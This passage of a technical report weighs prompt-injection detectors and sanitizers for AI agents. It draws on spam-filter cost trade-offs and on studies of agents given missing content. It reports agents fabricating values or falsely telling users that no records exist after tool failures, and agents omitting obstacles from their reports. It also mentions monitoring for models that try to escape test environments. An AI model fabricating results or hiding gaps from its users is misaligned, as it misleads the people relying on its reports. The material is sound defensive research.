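The last row may be closest to the truth for the open web. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed injections on about 11,700 pages, or roughly 1 in 100,000. They describe the figure as a lower bound because they searched for known phrases and could have missed disguised or non-English text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes Google as finding 32% more malicious cases in web snapshots from February 2026 than in those from November 2025. An increase of that size would hardly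 change the last row.

These figures don't apply to email, since attackers can write to a chosen company as often as they like. Microsoft counted almost 10,000 attempts in four weeks, but that count can't be turned into a rate because it was given without the number of emails scanned. A company has to estimate the share of emails that contain attacks from its own traffic, and should repeat the calculation with estimates ten times higher and ten times lower.

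*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argues that a usable detector needs an extremely low false-positive rate for this reason. The problem is worse for a model provider that screens all its customers' traffic, because much of that traffic is ordinary chat, in which users have little reason to attack themselves. The paper's detector caught 65.3% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 9.4% for the best earlier detector. In the example with 100 injections, it would raise about 65 true alarms and 100 false ones. It would miss 17 more attacks than the detector with a 1% false-positive rate but block about 900 fewer legitimate outputs. The paper's test left out tool calls, so this comparison only illustrates the trade-off.

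### How spam researchers weighed the two errors

Designers of email filters faced the same trade-off a generation earlier, and they usually treated losing a legitimate message as the worse error. Spam that gets through wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but a lost message may be important, and the reader may never know it was lost.

In 2000, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, put this into a formula. They assumed that blocking a legitimate message costs λ times as much as letting a spam message through. If a message is spam with probability P, blocking it has an expected cost of λ(1 − P) and delivering it has an expected cost of P. Blocking is cheaper when P is greater than λ/(1 + λ), which is therefore the right threshold. The value of λ depends on what happens to a blocked message:

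| What the filter does | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Deletes the message** | 999 | 0.999 |
| **Returns it and asks the sender to use a private address** | 9 | 0.9 |
| **Marks it and leaves it in the mailbox** | 1 | 0.5 |

The researchers chose these values by judgement. The 999 comes from an earlier study's threshold of 0.999, and the 9 allows for the extra work of resending a message. In a related paper, *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues suggested that λ could be 1 even for returned messages if the recipient doesn't care about the sender's extra work.

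Both papers use the total cost ratio to compare a filter with having no filter. The ratio is the number of spam messages divided by the weighted total of the filter's errors, where each missed spam message counts as 1 and each blocked legitimate message counts as λ. A ratio below 1 means the filter does more harm than good. The test collection had 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, so at λ = 999 blocking one legitimate message counted as worse than letting through all the spam. One version of the filter caught 74% of the spam and blocked only about two legitimate messages, but its ratio at that λ was 0.23. A similar version scored 3.73 at λ = 9. The researchers concluded that the filter wasn't viable if it deleted what it blocked.

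Others doubted that a single value of λ could be right. The TREC spam track, a public comparison of filters at a US government conference on text retrieval, reported the two errors separately. In *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, Cormack and Lynam (2005) call them the ham misclassification percentage ("ham" is legitimate mail) and the spam misclassification percentage. They agree that losing ham is considerably worse, but say the risk depends on the message's importance and how likely the user is to notice the mistake. They compare the two errors to a car's death rate and fuel consumption, which a buyer wants to keep both low but cannot sensibly add together.

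They also rejected plain accuracy, the share of all messages that a filter classifies correctly, because it encourages thresholds that don't suit the filter's purpose. To get a single score, they averaged the two error rates on a scale of odds. One filter that lost 0.38% of ham and missed 1.24% of spam scored 0.69%. Halving either error rate improves this score about equally, so nobody has to choose a value of λ to calculate it. The score is fair for ranking filters but of little use for setting a threshold, which does require that choice. The track also reported how much spam each filter missed when it lost exactly 0.1% of ham. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) reports that majority opinion favoured fewer ham errors, though "not at all costs".

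A count of errors also doesn't show which messages a filter blocks. In one person's mailbox of 6,231 legitimate messages, one TREC filter blocked two, an automated message and one from a mailing list, but it let through a third of the spam. Another let through 5% of the spam but blocked 98 legitimate messages, including 28 personal ones.

The 1% false-positive rate that researchers use to compare injection detectors has no special justification. *"In vivo" spam filtering* points out that a 2003 data-mining competition gave no reason for requiring a false-positive rate of 1% or less. The paper argues that only the end user knows how much harm a filter's mistakes do, and that the user should be able to set approximate weights for them.

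### Whether the weighting carries over to prompt injection

λ is well above 1 for a spam filter that deletes mail, but it may be below 1 for prompt injection, because one successful attack can do more harm than the loss of many legitimate messages.

An invented example shows how to estimate λ. Suppose that 1 in 100 injections that reach the manufacturer's agent succeeds, and that each success costs $50,000. A missed injection then costs $500 on average. Most blocked outputs cost nothing, but a few lose an order, so the average cost is $50. λ is therefore 0.1, and the formula gives a threshold of about 0.09. Now suppose that the company limits the agent's powers so that a successful attack can cost no more than $1,000. A missed injection then costs at most $10 on average, λ is at least 5, and the threshold rises to 0.83 or higher. Fixed limits of the kind David C recommends therefore reduce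 losses from attacks and also let the company block less legitimate mail.

Even at a low λ, a detector that flags freely can do more harm than good. In the base-rate example, the detector blocked 999 legitimate outputs and missed 18 injections. At λ = 0.1, which counts one missed injection as ten blocked outputs, those errors are as bad as 118 missed injections. With no filter, the company would have missed only 100. The total cost ratio is therefore 0.85, and the company would be better off without the detector. The detector would break even if a missed injection were about 12 times as bad as a blocked output, because it raises about 12 false alarms for each true one. If 1 output in 100 contained an injection, the ratio would be 3.6 and the filter would clearly be worthwhile. It would also be worthwhile at 1 in 1,000 with the error rates that Jacob and colleagues achieved, where the ratio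 is about 2.2.

Some differences from spam make these sums less certain. A single loss could ruin the company even if the average loss is low, which is a reason to give injections more weight than their expected cost. Attackers may also send more injections once they learn that a company has no filter. However, the two factors that Cormack and Lynam name suggest a higher cost for silent removal, because an agent's user is unlikely to notice that an output is missing.

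The formula is also valid only if a detector's score is a true probability. PIGuard's score of 1.00 for "Password updated." shows that it may not be, and even a threshold of 0.999 would have blocked that message. A company should therefore use λ to weigh the errors it has measured at several thresholds, not to calculate the threshold directly.

### Measuring on the company's own traffic

The developer first saves a few weeks of real tool outputs, each exactly as the detector receives it, including field names, and records which task each belongs to. Meanwhile, the detector should score outputs without removing any. If the company can't turn removal off, the sample must include what the detector removed, or it will contain only text the detector let through. Saving the scores as well as the verdicts lets the company try other thresholds later without running the detector again.

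Someone then has to decide which flagged outputs were legitimate. It's best to read everything that scored above the lowest threshold being considered, plus a random sample of the rest. Labelling mistakes can ruin the result. In one TREC mailbox of 49,086 messages, the owner's reports had left 421 spam messages labelled as legitimate. According to Cormack and Lynam, those labels would have raised the best filters' apparent false-positive rates more than tenfold. They corrected the labels by running several filters and rereading every message on which a filter and the label disagreed. The same method works for injections, since a real attack mislabelled as legitimate counts as a false positive for any detector that catches it.

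The company can now count false positives for each tool, for long and short outputs, and for routine and important messages. It should count blocked tasks directly instead of relying on the formula. It should calculate error margins by resampling whole tasks, as Liu did for the task block rates, because false positives in the same task aren't independent.

The lower the false-alarm rate a company hopes to confirm, the more legitimate outputs it needs to test. If a detector flags none of 300 legitimate outputs, its true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 legitimate outputs if none are flagged, and more if any are.

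A developer can estimate how many attacks the detector misses by adding known injections to copies of the data in a test system and repeating the same tool calls, as Liu did. The estimate will be too low, because real attackers can adapt to the detector.

The last step is to compare thresholds. The table below uses invented figures for a month in which the purchasing agent reads 12,000 outputs for 3,000 tasks. The company expects 12 of the outputs to contain injections and has set λ = 0.1. The cost column adds 1 for each missed injection and 0.1 for each blocked legitimate output.

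| Threshold | Legitimate outputs blocked | Tasks blocked | Injections missed, on average | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12.0 |
| **0.5** | 240 | 210 | 1.2 | 25.2 |
| **0.9** | 60 | 55 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| **0.99** | 6 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| **0.999** | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9.1 |

The default threshold of 0.5 catches the most attacks, but its total loss is twice that of having no filter. The best threshold here is 0.99. If the company is unsure of λ, it can repeat the calculation with other values; at λ = 0.01, for example, a threshold of 0.9 gives the lowest loss. The right λ also depends on what the software does with flagged outputs, because an output that arrives with a warning does less harm than one that is removed. If no threshold gives an acceptable result, the company should check the detector's format and source settings, then try another detector. In Liu's study, results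 differed far more between detectors than they could with a small change of threshold.

A threshold that looks best on one sample may do so partly by chance. Liu chose the 1% thresholds on the same outputs used for testing and notes that this favours the detectors. A company can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on one month's outputs and checking it on the next month's. It should measure the false-positive rate again when the supplier updates the detector or a developer changes a tool's output, since a different layout alone can change the rate several-fold.

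## What agents do when content is missing

The harm from a wrongly blocked message depends on what the agent does without it. Suppose an agent handles a buyer's supplier emails and one is blocked. If the agent reports that it couldn't read one of them, the buyer spends a minute opening the mailbox. But if it reports that no supplier needs an answer, the buyer has no reason to check the mailbox.

Researchers have studied how agents respond to missing content mostly by deliberately making their tools fail. Like a filter, a broken tool can leave the model with an error message, an empty result, a placeholder or a text with a piece missing. Agents usually admitted a failure when the tool reported it, but they often gave a wrong answer when the tool's reply looked normal.

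### When the status field reports success

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked a model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account or the stock level of a product. The software forced the model to call the tool, then returned a reply with no usable answer, no matter how many times the model retried. The benchmark has 1,024 of these questions, set in 16 fictional company systems. The main analysis uses 688 of them. In the other 336, the tool's description didn't cover the requested fact, so a model could truthfully refuse for that reason.

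The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, and used the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade its answers. An answer counted as dishonest if it gave a value without any warning or refused for a false reason, such as a policy that doesn't exist. In the main test, 96 of the 97 dishonest answers gave a value, and one was a false refusal.

The model was instructed to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The table shows how often it answered dishonestly after each type of failure, with 86 questions per type.

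| What the tool returned | Status field | Dishonest answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **"[REDACTED]" in place of the value** | ok | 45.3 |
| **Unreadable characters in place of the value** | ok | 23.3 |
| **Outdated information or an unavailable value** | ok | 18.6 |
| **A reply without the necessary field** | ok | 14.0 |
| **No data** | ok | 8.1 |
| **A reply that broke off before the value** | ok | 3.5 |
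| **A server error** | error | 0.0 |
| **A timeout** | error | 0.0 |

The six types with the status "ok" average 18.8% dishonest answers. The two with an error status produced none in 172 questions, which suggests a true rate below about 2%.

The 45.3% fabrication rate includes both invented values and answers that repeat the unusable content as though it were the value, such as giving the balance as "[REDACTED]". A person who read "[REDACTED]" would see that something was wrong, but an invented balance of $4,182.30 would probably deceive them. The rates by failure type don't separate the two, so the share of invented values after a redaction could be much lower than 45.3%. The distinction matters less if other software reads the answer, because a program may copy either one into an order or a report.

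The model answered dishonestly in 14.10% of all cases with this instruction and in 10.17% without it. The researchers also tested the standard prompts of three toolkits for building agents. The rate was 12.06% with smolagents, 13.41% with LlamaIndex and 24.67% with CrewAI, although they used a simpler procedure for the last two. They read the prompts of nine toolkits in all, and none included instructions for handling a failed tool, so a company that builds its agent with one of these toolkits has to write those itself.

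### Partial data that looks complete

When an agent is asked for one account balance and the balance is missing, the gap is obvious. In longer tasks, an agent may receive enough data to produce an answer but too little to get it right.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks of this longer kind, which involved real files, small databases and a local web server. The software introduced one of nine faults at a chosen tool call, but every task had another route to the correct answer. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a small and a large version of Llama 3.1. Across 2,100 runs with a planned fault, they reached the correct result in 45.6%, gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3% and failed honestly in 37.1%. The study counts every wrong or unsupported answer as fabrication, so the 17.3% may include some ordinary mistakes.

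The most harmful fault returned partial data. For a file or database query, the tool left out some rows, and for a web page it could change the numbers. Agents fabricated in 38.3% of these runs. One agent had to add up a company's revenue but received only half the rows. It reported 32,000 as the total "across all rows", when the correct figure was 48,750. The rate when data was actually damaged is probably higher, because in 101 of the 324 runs the fault either never occurred or had nothing to change.

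None of the other eight faults led to fabrication in more than 16.4% of runs. When the operating system denied permission to read a file, agents failed honestly in 78.1% of runs and reached the correct result in only 6.6%. A clear refusal seems to make agents honest but also to stop them from completing most tasks.

A further experiment points to a different explanation. The researchers kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned:

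| What the tool returned | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Misleading partial data** | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| **A valid but empty result** | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| **A message that the data was unavailable** | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

Agents did best when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. They fabricated less than half as often as with partial data, and they found the correct answer more often, presumably because they looked for it elsewhere. Success was probably low after a permission error because the file was locked, which would have stopped other tools from reading it too. The researchers had also barred agents from changing the file's permissions. Without that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct results rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, though the small Llama model's reached only 4.2%.

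A filter's notice can therefore help an agent finish its task if the agent has another permitted source. The purchasing agent might find the supplier's deadline in the order system, or ask the buyer to open the email. If the deadline appears only in the email and the filter screens every tool that can read it, the agent can only report that the deadline is missing.

The difference between the empty result (19.8%) and the message (16.0%) could be chance, but both differ from partial data by too much to be chance. This is a concern for sanitizers because the text they leave behind can look complete. However, the experiment used rows and numbers, and an email with one sentence missing may affect an agent differently.

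DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none when a message told it that the data was unavailable. The small Llama model fabricated in 37% and 33% of runs respectively, so the message made little difference. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest fabrication rate across all faults, 5.5%, but it still fabricated in 27.2% of runs with the partial-data fault in the main experiment.

### Accepting faulty data without comment

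Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that kept retrying a broken tool invented answers less often than those that retried it little or not at all. Among runs with a lasting fault, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of cases, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all.

In the more common pattern, which the paper calls silent ingestion, the agent accepts faulty data as valid, doesn't mention a problem, and builds its answer on the data. When a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. The retry counts are weak evidence on their own, because different faults lead to different numbers of retries and the 55 remaining runs are too few to show whether repeating the call helps. The experiment that changed only the tool's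 reply supports the explanation better.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured more directly whether agents notice a fault. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families worked on 24 tasks, including travel booking, trading and file management. In most of the 1,920 trials, the software was set to introduce a single fault, after which the tools worked normally. Some faults produced an explicit error, such as a timeout or a message that a tool no longer existed. Others returned a plausible but wrong result, in which a number had changed by 20 to 60%, a list was missing an item or a field had different content. The analysis covers 1,694 trials and excludes those in which the planned fault never occurred.

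A separate model read what the agent said after the faulty call and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong result. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms that coincided with a fault. Compared with that baseline, an explicit error raised the rate by 64.5 percentage points and a plausible wrong result raised it by 32.

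The three types of explicit error had almost identical rates, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although one needs only a retry and another needs a new plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error signal than to the content of the reply. Of these faults, a list with a missing item is the closest to a filter that drops one email out of ten, but the 58.8% figure combines it with all the other plausible wrong results.

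A check of the agent's actions may miss the problem too. After a plausible wrong result, the final state of the simulated systems matched that of a fault-free run about as often as two fault-free runs matched each other. Kraishan points out that when the agent only reads a wrong value, the error changes what it tells the user, not what it does to the system. A missing supplier request to confirm an order could affect both, because the agent would leave the order unconfirmed and report that nothing was outstanding.

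### Searches that return nothing

If a detector removes the only email in a tool output and the software still reports success, the output looks to the agent like a search that found nothing. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial data services create the same ambiguity without any filter. On one service that searches for people by job, a query with the seniority "vp" returned 28,417 results, while the same query with "vice_president" returned no results and no error. The service didn't recognise the term, but its reply looked as if no such people existed.

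The researchers gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer with these services. Of 192 complete attempts, 94 ended with an empty result because the service didn't accept a term. In 41% of these, the model falsely told the user that no records matched. In 12%, it gave a figure of its own, such as an estimate that 5 to 7 million engineers work at American companies. One model produced most of these invented figures. Most of the answers included some caution, but 28% said without hedging that no records existed.

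The models made no such denials when the same services returned real records, so the empty results probably caused them. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, whose software connected the models to the services. This affiliation matters more for their claims about the services than for their findings on what the models told users.

In Sethi and colleagues' test, an empty result led to a dishonest answer only 8.1% of the time. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. The researchers asked for the balance of a named account, and "none" isn't a sensible balance. But when a user asks which people or records match a description, as a buyer does when asking whether any supplier needs a reply, "none" is a good answer and an empty result seems to support it.

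In 11 of the 94 attempts, the model searched again with a different term before it answered, but none of those searches found any records. It might try "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", while the service accepted only "it". A purchasing agent would have even less chance of finding an email that the filter had removed, because the filter would probably remove it again after every search.

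When a search returns nothing, Li and colleagues recommend repeating it without its restrictions. If the broader search returns records, the original term may have been the problem. This is a good test for a misunderstood query, but it can't reveal a filter, because the broader search passes through the same filter and returns everything except the missing email.

### Visible and hidden gaps

Cut-off data led to dishonest answers in only 3.5% of cases in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, but partial data led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*. The studies used different models and scoring, but they differed more in what the agent could see. In the first study, the tool's reply broke off before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report and could see why. In the second, the agent received fewer rows than it should have, and each remaining row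 looked normal. An agent can calculate a total just as easily from half the rows, and nothing in the result shows that it's wrong.

A filter can leave either kind of gap in the supplier's email. If it removes everything from the request to the end, as *SPILLWAY* does, the email may stop after the greeting and order number, which looks odd. If it removes only the sentence with the deadline, the greeting, order number and signature still make a complete, polite email. The gap is hardest to notice when a detector drops one email out of ten, because the agent has no reason to expect ten.

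In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find hidden gaps under easy conditions. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Each model received the original and the shortened version and had to list the missing lines, which a simple program can do perfectly. The score combines how many missing lines the model found with how many of its listed lines were missing. Of 14 models, the best averaged 71.2 out of 100. Finding inserted lines was much easier, and three models that searched poems for them all scored about 99.5.

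Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, at least for poems and numbers. This is a problem for filtering, because filters usually remove a small part of what an agent reads.

Scores improved when the researchers marked each gap with a placeholder that read "missing line":

| Model | No placeholder | With placeholder |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 66.9 | 83.3 |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 35.5 | 52.1 |
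| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 40.2 | 62.1 |

A row of underscores also helped, but less. The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of a text against each other. The mechanism can weigh a placeholder but not a deleted line. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a placeholder also makes the task easier by showing the model where to look.

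An agent behind a filter has a harder job than any of these models because it never receives the original. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a test closer to the agent's situation, in which GPT-5.1 reviewed lists of acceptable answers, some with a wrong item added and others with a correct item missing. On lists whose full contents the researchers could establish, the model caught added items at a rate 0.28 above its false-alarm rate. For missing items, the margin was 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance.

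*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of models that check clinical notes, points out that placeholders can't help a reviewer who has to find the gap first. Whoever inserts the placeholder must already know where the text is missing. But filtering software has the exact position of any sentence it cuts, so it can mark the gap with almost no extra work.

But a marker isn't always enough, as the 45.3% for "[REDACTED]" shows. *AbsenceBench* asked which lines were missing, so the placeholder pointed to the answer. In the test with redacted values, the question was about a balance, and "[REDACTED]" appeared in place of the balance. The status field indicated that the call had succeeded, and the prompt told the model to rely on the returned value. A model that followed those signals would treat the placeholder as the answer. A placeholder shows where text is missing, but the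 model may also need a status field that marks the call as failed. A filter that writes "[REDACTED]" into an email's body and leaves the error flag unset gives the model contradictory information.

### Instructions and checks that reduce the errors

A company that has no control over its filter can still change the agent's instructions. Sethi and colleagues added a short instruction to their prompt requiring the model to write a line before answering that gave the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED". The instruction listed errors, empty results and redacted placeholders among the failures. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of the 688 questions (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). The addition improved 92 answers and made one worse.

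Other instructions to check the tool's result worked less well, leaving 4.51% or 6.54% of answers dishonest. The researchers think the status line works because it gives the model something definite to say instead of an answer. The instruction's list of failures may also have helped, since it covers most of the faults in the test. Adding the line to the three toolkits' own prompts reduced the rate of dishonest answers from 28.29% to 6.09% for CrewAI (on half of the company systems), from 13.41% to 3.56% for LlamaIndex and from 12.06% to 5.81% for smolagents.

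Software can read the status line too and alert the user whenever the status is "FAILED". Between 99.7% and 99.9% of the answers with that status were honest reports. When the model left out the line, it fabricated almost half the time, so a missing line should also trigger an alert.

The experiment couldn't measure the line's downsides when the tools work. Every tool reply in it was unusable, so a model that wrote "FAILED" every time would have had a perfect score. Before a company adopts the line, it should run the agent on ordinary tasks and count how often the agent rejects good data.

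The line also works only if the model detects that a result is unusable, and agents fail to do this when a gap is hidden. Kaynar and colleagues tested a related instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value. It reduced fabrication from 15% to 6% after a permission error, but with partial data the rate barely changed, from 38% to 40%. Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected 60.6% of plausible wrong results without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

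The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share of correct results stayed the same. Kraishan, however, found that models built for extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models changed their plans more often after a fault but recovered no better.

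These results don't directly contradict each other. One experiment compared the same model with and without reasoning and graded its final answer, while the other compared different models and judged their output immediately after the fault. A reasoning model may detect a problem without mentioning it, and Kraishan's method would count that as a failure to notice. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a model sold for its reasoning will be better at spotting missing content.

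A second model can supervise the agent. Kaynar and colleagues combined a stronger model with ordinary code that checked whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the tool outputs or followed from them. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and correct results rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, fabrication fell proportionally much less, from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs the supervisor never intervened, because it started only after an error had appeared. The code couldn't detect the problem either, since a total calculated from half the rows agrees with the rows the agent received. A supervisor that reads only what passed the filter has the same information gap as the agent. To find out what is missing, it needs the content from before the filter or an independent list of what should be there.

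*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* offers some support for using a list. The researchers searched automatically for better instructions for a model that checks clinical notes, and the best instructions they found made the model go through an explicit list of items. This turned the check for missing content into a series of checks for items that should be present. The manufacturer could do the same with its open orders. If the agent has to give the latest supplier message for each order, an order with no message stands out, and the buyer can look into it. The list wouldn't help with a message nobody expected, such as a supplier's warning about a defective part.

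### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

An agent may detect that content is missing and still not tell its user. This differs from silent ingestion, in which the agent does not detect the gap.

An agent might not pass on a filter's notice that content was withheld. For example, a purchasing agent might read that the filter had withheld a supplier's email, deal with the other emails and tell the buyer that the morning's mail was done. If software sent the notice directly to the buyer, the buyer wouldn't have to rely on the agent to report it.

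A company choosing a model can look for related tests in the developer's system card, the document that describes a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes "Broken Search Tool" among its tests for deceptive interactions with users. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". A new version of a model may do worse on such tests, so the company should check again before upgrading.

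### From broken tools to filters

In all of the tool experiments, the researchers chose where to introduce faults. A filter instead removes text based on its content, and a prompt injection filter is most likely to remove text that reads like an instruction. In supplier mail, this is often the sentence that the agent should act on. Losing it may therefore do more damage than losing a random row, and may be harder to notice, because an email without its request looks like an email that needs no reply.

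In most of these studies, the task also specified what the agent had to find. An agent that has to report an account balance can detect that the balance is missing. The purchasing agent's task is to read whatever has arrived, so it doesn't specify any message whose absence the agent could detect.

Several of the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025 and Llama 3.1 from 2024. Current models may well make fewer of these mistakes, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a new agent will make them. The finding that agents do better with an explicit error than with a hidden gap is more likely to hold for new models, since it appeared in several model families and in studies with different tasks. DeepSeek-V4, which had the lowest fabrication rate in its study, also did better with an explicit error.

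A company can test its own agent directly. It needs a set of tasks in which one harmless message determines the right action, such as an email that asks for a confirmation by Friday. The agent does each task under four conditions:

- The message arrives unchanged.
- The filter removes it and leaves no sign.
- The filter removes it and the tool reports an error.
- The message never existed, and the agent has nothing to find.

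The first condition shows whether the agent can do the task, and the last shows how often it reports a problem when nothing is missing. Kraishan's 26.8% is a reason to include the last condition. For each run, someone records whether the agent took the right action, told the user that something was missing, or carried on as if the message didn't exist. A company that uses a sanitizer should add a condition that removes only the request from the message.

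The agent should work in a copy of the mail and order systems, so that its mistakes have no consequences. It should also do each task several times, because it can act differently each time. If the agent gave a wrong answer in 35% of runs with silent removal and 16% of runs with an error message, about 80 independent runs of each would usually be enough to show the difference. Repeated runs of one task aren't fully independent, so 80 different tasks would give a more reliable result than eight tasks with ten runs each.

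## Choosing what happens to flagged content and what the agent is told

Whoever runs a detector must also choose what the software does with items that score above the threshold. That choice can determine whether a wrongly flagged email takes a minute of the buyer's time or loses the company an order.

The software can drop the item, cut out the suspect part, replace the text with a marker, deliver the item with a warning, hold it for a person to review or stop the task. The table compares these actions for a supplier email that a detector flags after the mail tool has fetched it.

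| Action | Does the suspect text reach the agent? | Legitimate content lost after a false alarm | Does the agent know? | Who can recover the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drop the item** | No | The whole tool output | No | The buyer, from the mailbox, but with no cue to look |
| **Cut out the suspect part** | No, if the cut is accurate | The flagged text and sometimes its neighbours | Only if the gap is obvious | The buyer, from the mailbox, but with no cue to look |
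| **Replace it with a marker** | No | The same text as with dropping or cutting | Yes | The buyer, once the agent or the software reports the gap |
| **Deliver it with a warning** | Yes | None, unless the agent disregards the message | Yes | Nobody needs to |
| **Hold it for a person** | Only after release | The whole item, until someone releases it | Only if the software also sends a notice | The reviewer |
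| **Stop the task** | No | The item and all the work that remained | The agent has stopped, so the software must inform the buyer | The buyer, who also has to restart the task |

For a web page, which has no mailbox copy, recovery depends on whether the software saved the original.

Dropping flagged content is the simplest action and loses the most text. In *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 50-page financial report that a filter discards because of one injected sentence. A developer can limit the loss by having the detector score each email separately, so that a flag on one email doesn't remove the others.

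Cutting out only the suspect text preserves more, but the filter has to find where that text begins and ends. Datta and colleagues propose a sanitizer that removes sentences that don't fit the user's request, along with closely related neighbouring sentences, because an injection often runs over several sentences. If it flagged the supplier's request for confirmation, it might also remove the sentence about the reserved parts.

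Holding an item loses nothing permanently, but someone has to read it in time. In the invented month used earlier to compare thresholds, a threshold of 0.99 would flag about 13 items, which one person could read in half an hour. A threshold of 0.5 would flag about 250, or 12 per working day. Because 96% of those would be legitimate, a reviewer who released everything unread would almost always be right, and might well start doing so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem with permission requests. Users approve 93% of them, and over time they pay less attention to what they approve.

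Stopping the task can make an agent nearly useless. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the detector Sentinel, blocking the agent whenever it flagged anything. With no attack present, an agent running on GPT-4o completed 7% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 69% without the detector. Liu found that two versions of Sentinel raised false alarms in only 3% and 7% of the same benchmark's tasks, so much of the loss may come from how Das and colleagues set up the detector.

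Stopping the task makes more sense when the evidence of danger is strong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. A content filter flags text that someone else wrote, and an odd sentence in an email is a weaker reason to end a long task than a flagged escape attempt by the model itself.

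### How three sanitizers find what to cut

DataFilter, CommandSans and PISanitizer are all designed to remove an injection and keep the rest of the text. They scan for different things, so they would probably treat the supplier's request differently.

DataFilter is a small language model that receives the user's request and the tool output. It copies the output, leaving out commands and other material that don't serve the request. According to *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, its developers started from about 19,000 ordinary examples and trained the model to copy each one unchanged and to restore the original after they inserted a simulated attack.

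A filter that rewrites text can also add to it. Early versions of DataFilter sometimes removed an injection and then invented a continuation. The developers addressed this by training it on texts that broke off abruptly, so the model learned to stop where the original stopped. A company that uses such a filter should still have ordinary code check that every sentence in the filtered text also appears in the original.

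The user's request makes a large difference to what DataFilter removes. A version trained without the request stopped every attack on AgentDojo by discarding anything that resembled an instruction, including harmless ones. The agent's developer also has to supply the request in a short form, because the filter performs poorly on long messages full of tool descriptions and policies. For the purchasing agent, a request such as "read the supplier mail, update the orders and send any replies needed" may lead the filter to keep the supplier's sentence. But the filter's standing instructions list requests among the things to remove, so the company would have to test whether the filter keeps it.

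CommandSans classifies each token by whether it belongs to an instruction for an AI system, and it leaves in place instructions meant for people. One training example is an email that tells a man named John to post his application and pay money into a bank account by the end of the week. The email is followed by a note to an email assistant, and only the note is labeled for removal. Das and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the training texts and found errors in fewer than 5% of those they checked by hand.

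The supplier's request addresses the buyer, so CommandSans should leave it in place. It should also leave in place a fraudulent payment request addressed to a person. The distinction between text addressed to people and text addressed to an AI may become less useful as more companies buy through agents. A supplier who knows this might write, "To the ordering system: please confirm by Friday," which is a legitimate instruction to an AI.

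PISanitizer relies on the fact that an injection has to make a model obey it. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, give a small language model the text and tell it to do whatever the text says. The model produces a single token. The software then measures how much attention the model paid to each part of the text while producing it, in these steps:

1. For each token of the text, average the attention within each layer of the model and keep the highest of these averages.
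2. Smooth the values across neighbouring tokens, because an instruction normally covers several in a row.
3. Group peaks that lie close together and find the group with the highest value.
4. Delete that group if its value exceeds a threshold, then repeat on the remaining text, up to five times.

PISanitizer is designed not to use the user's task. When the researchers replaced the general instruction with the user's own question, the agent's score on one set of questions fell from 0.59 to 0.42. The small model attended to the passages that contained the answers, so the software deleted them. But without the task, PISanitizer cannot distinguish a useful instruction from a harmful one. In the supplier's email, the request to confirm is the only instruction, so PISanitizer would probably delete it.

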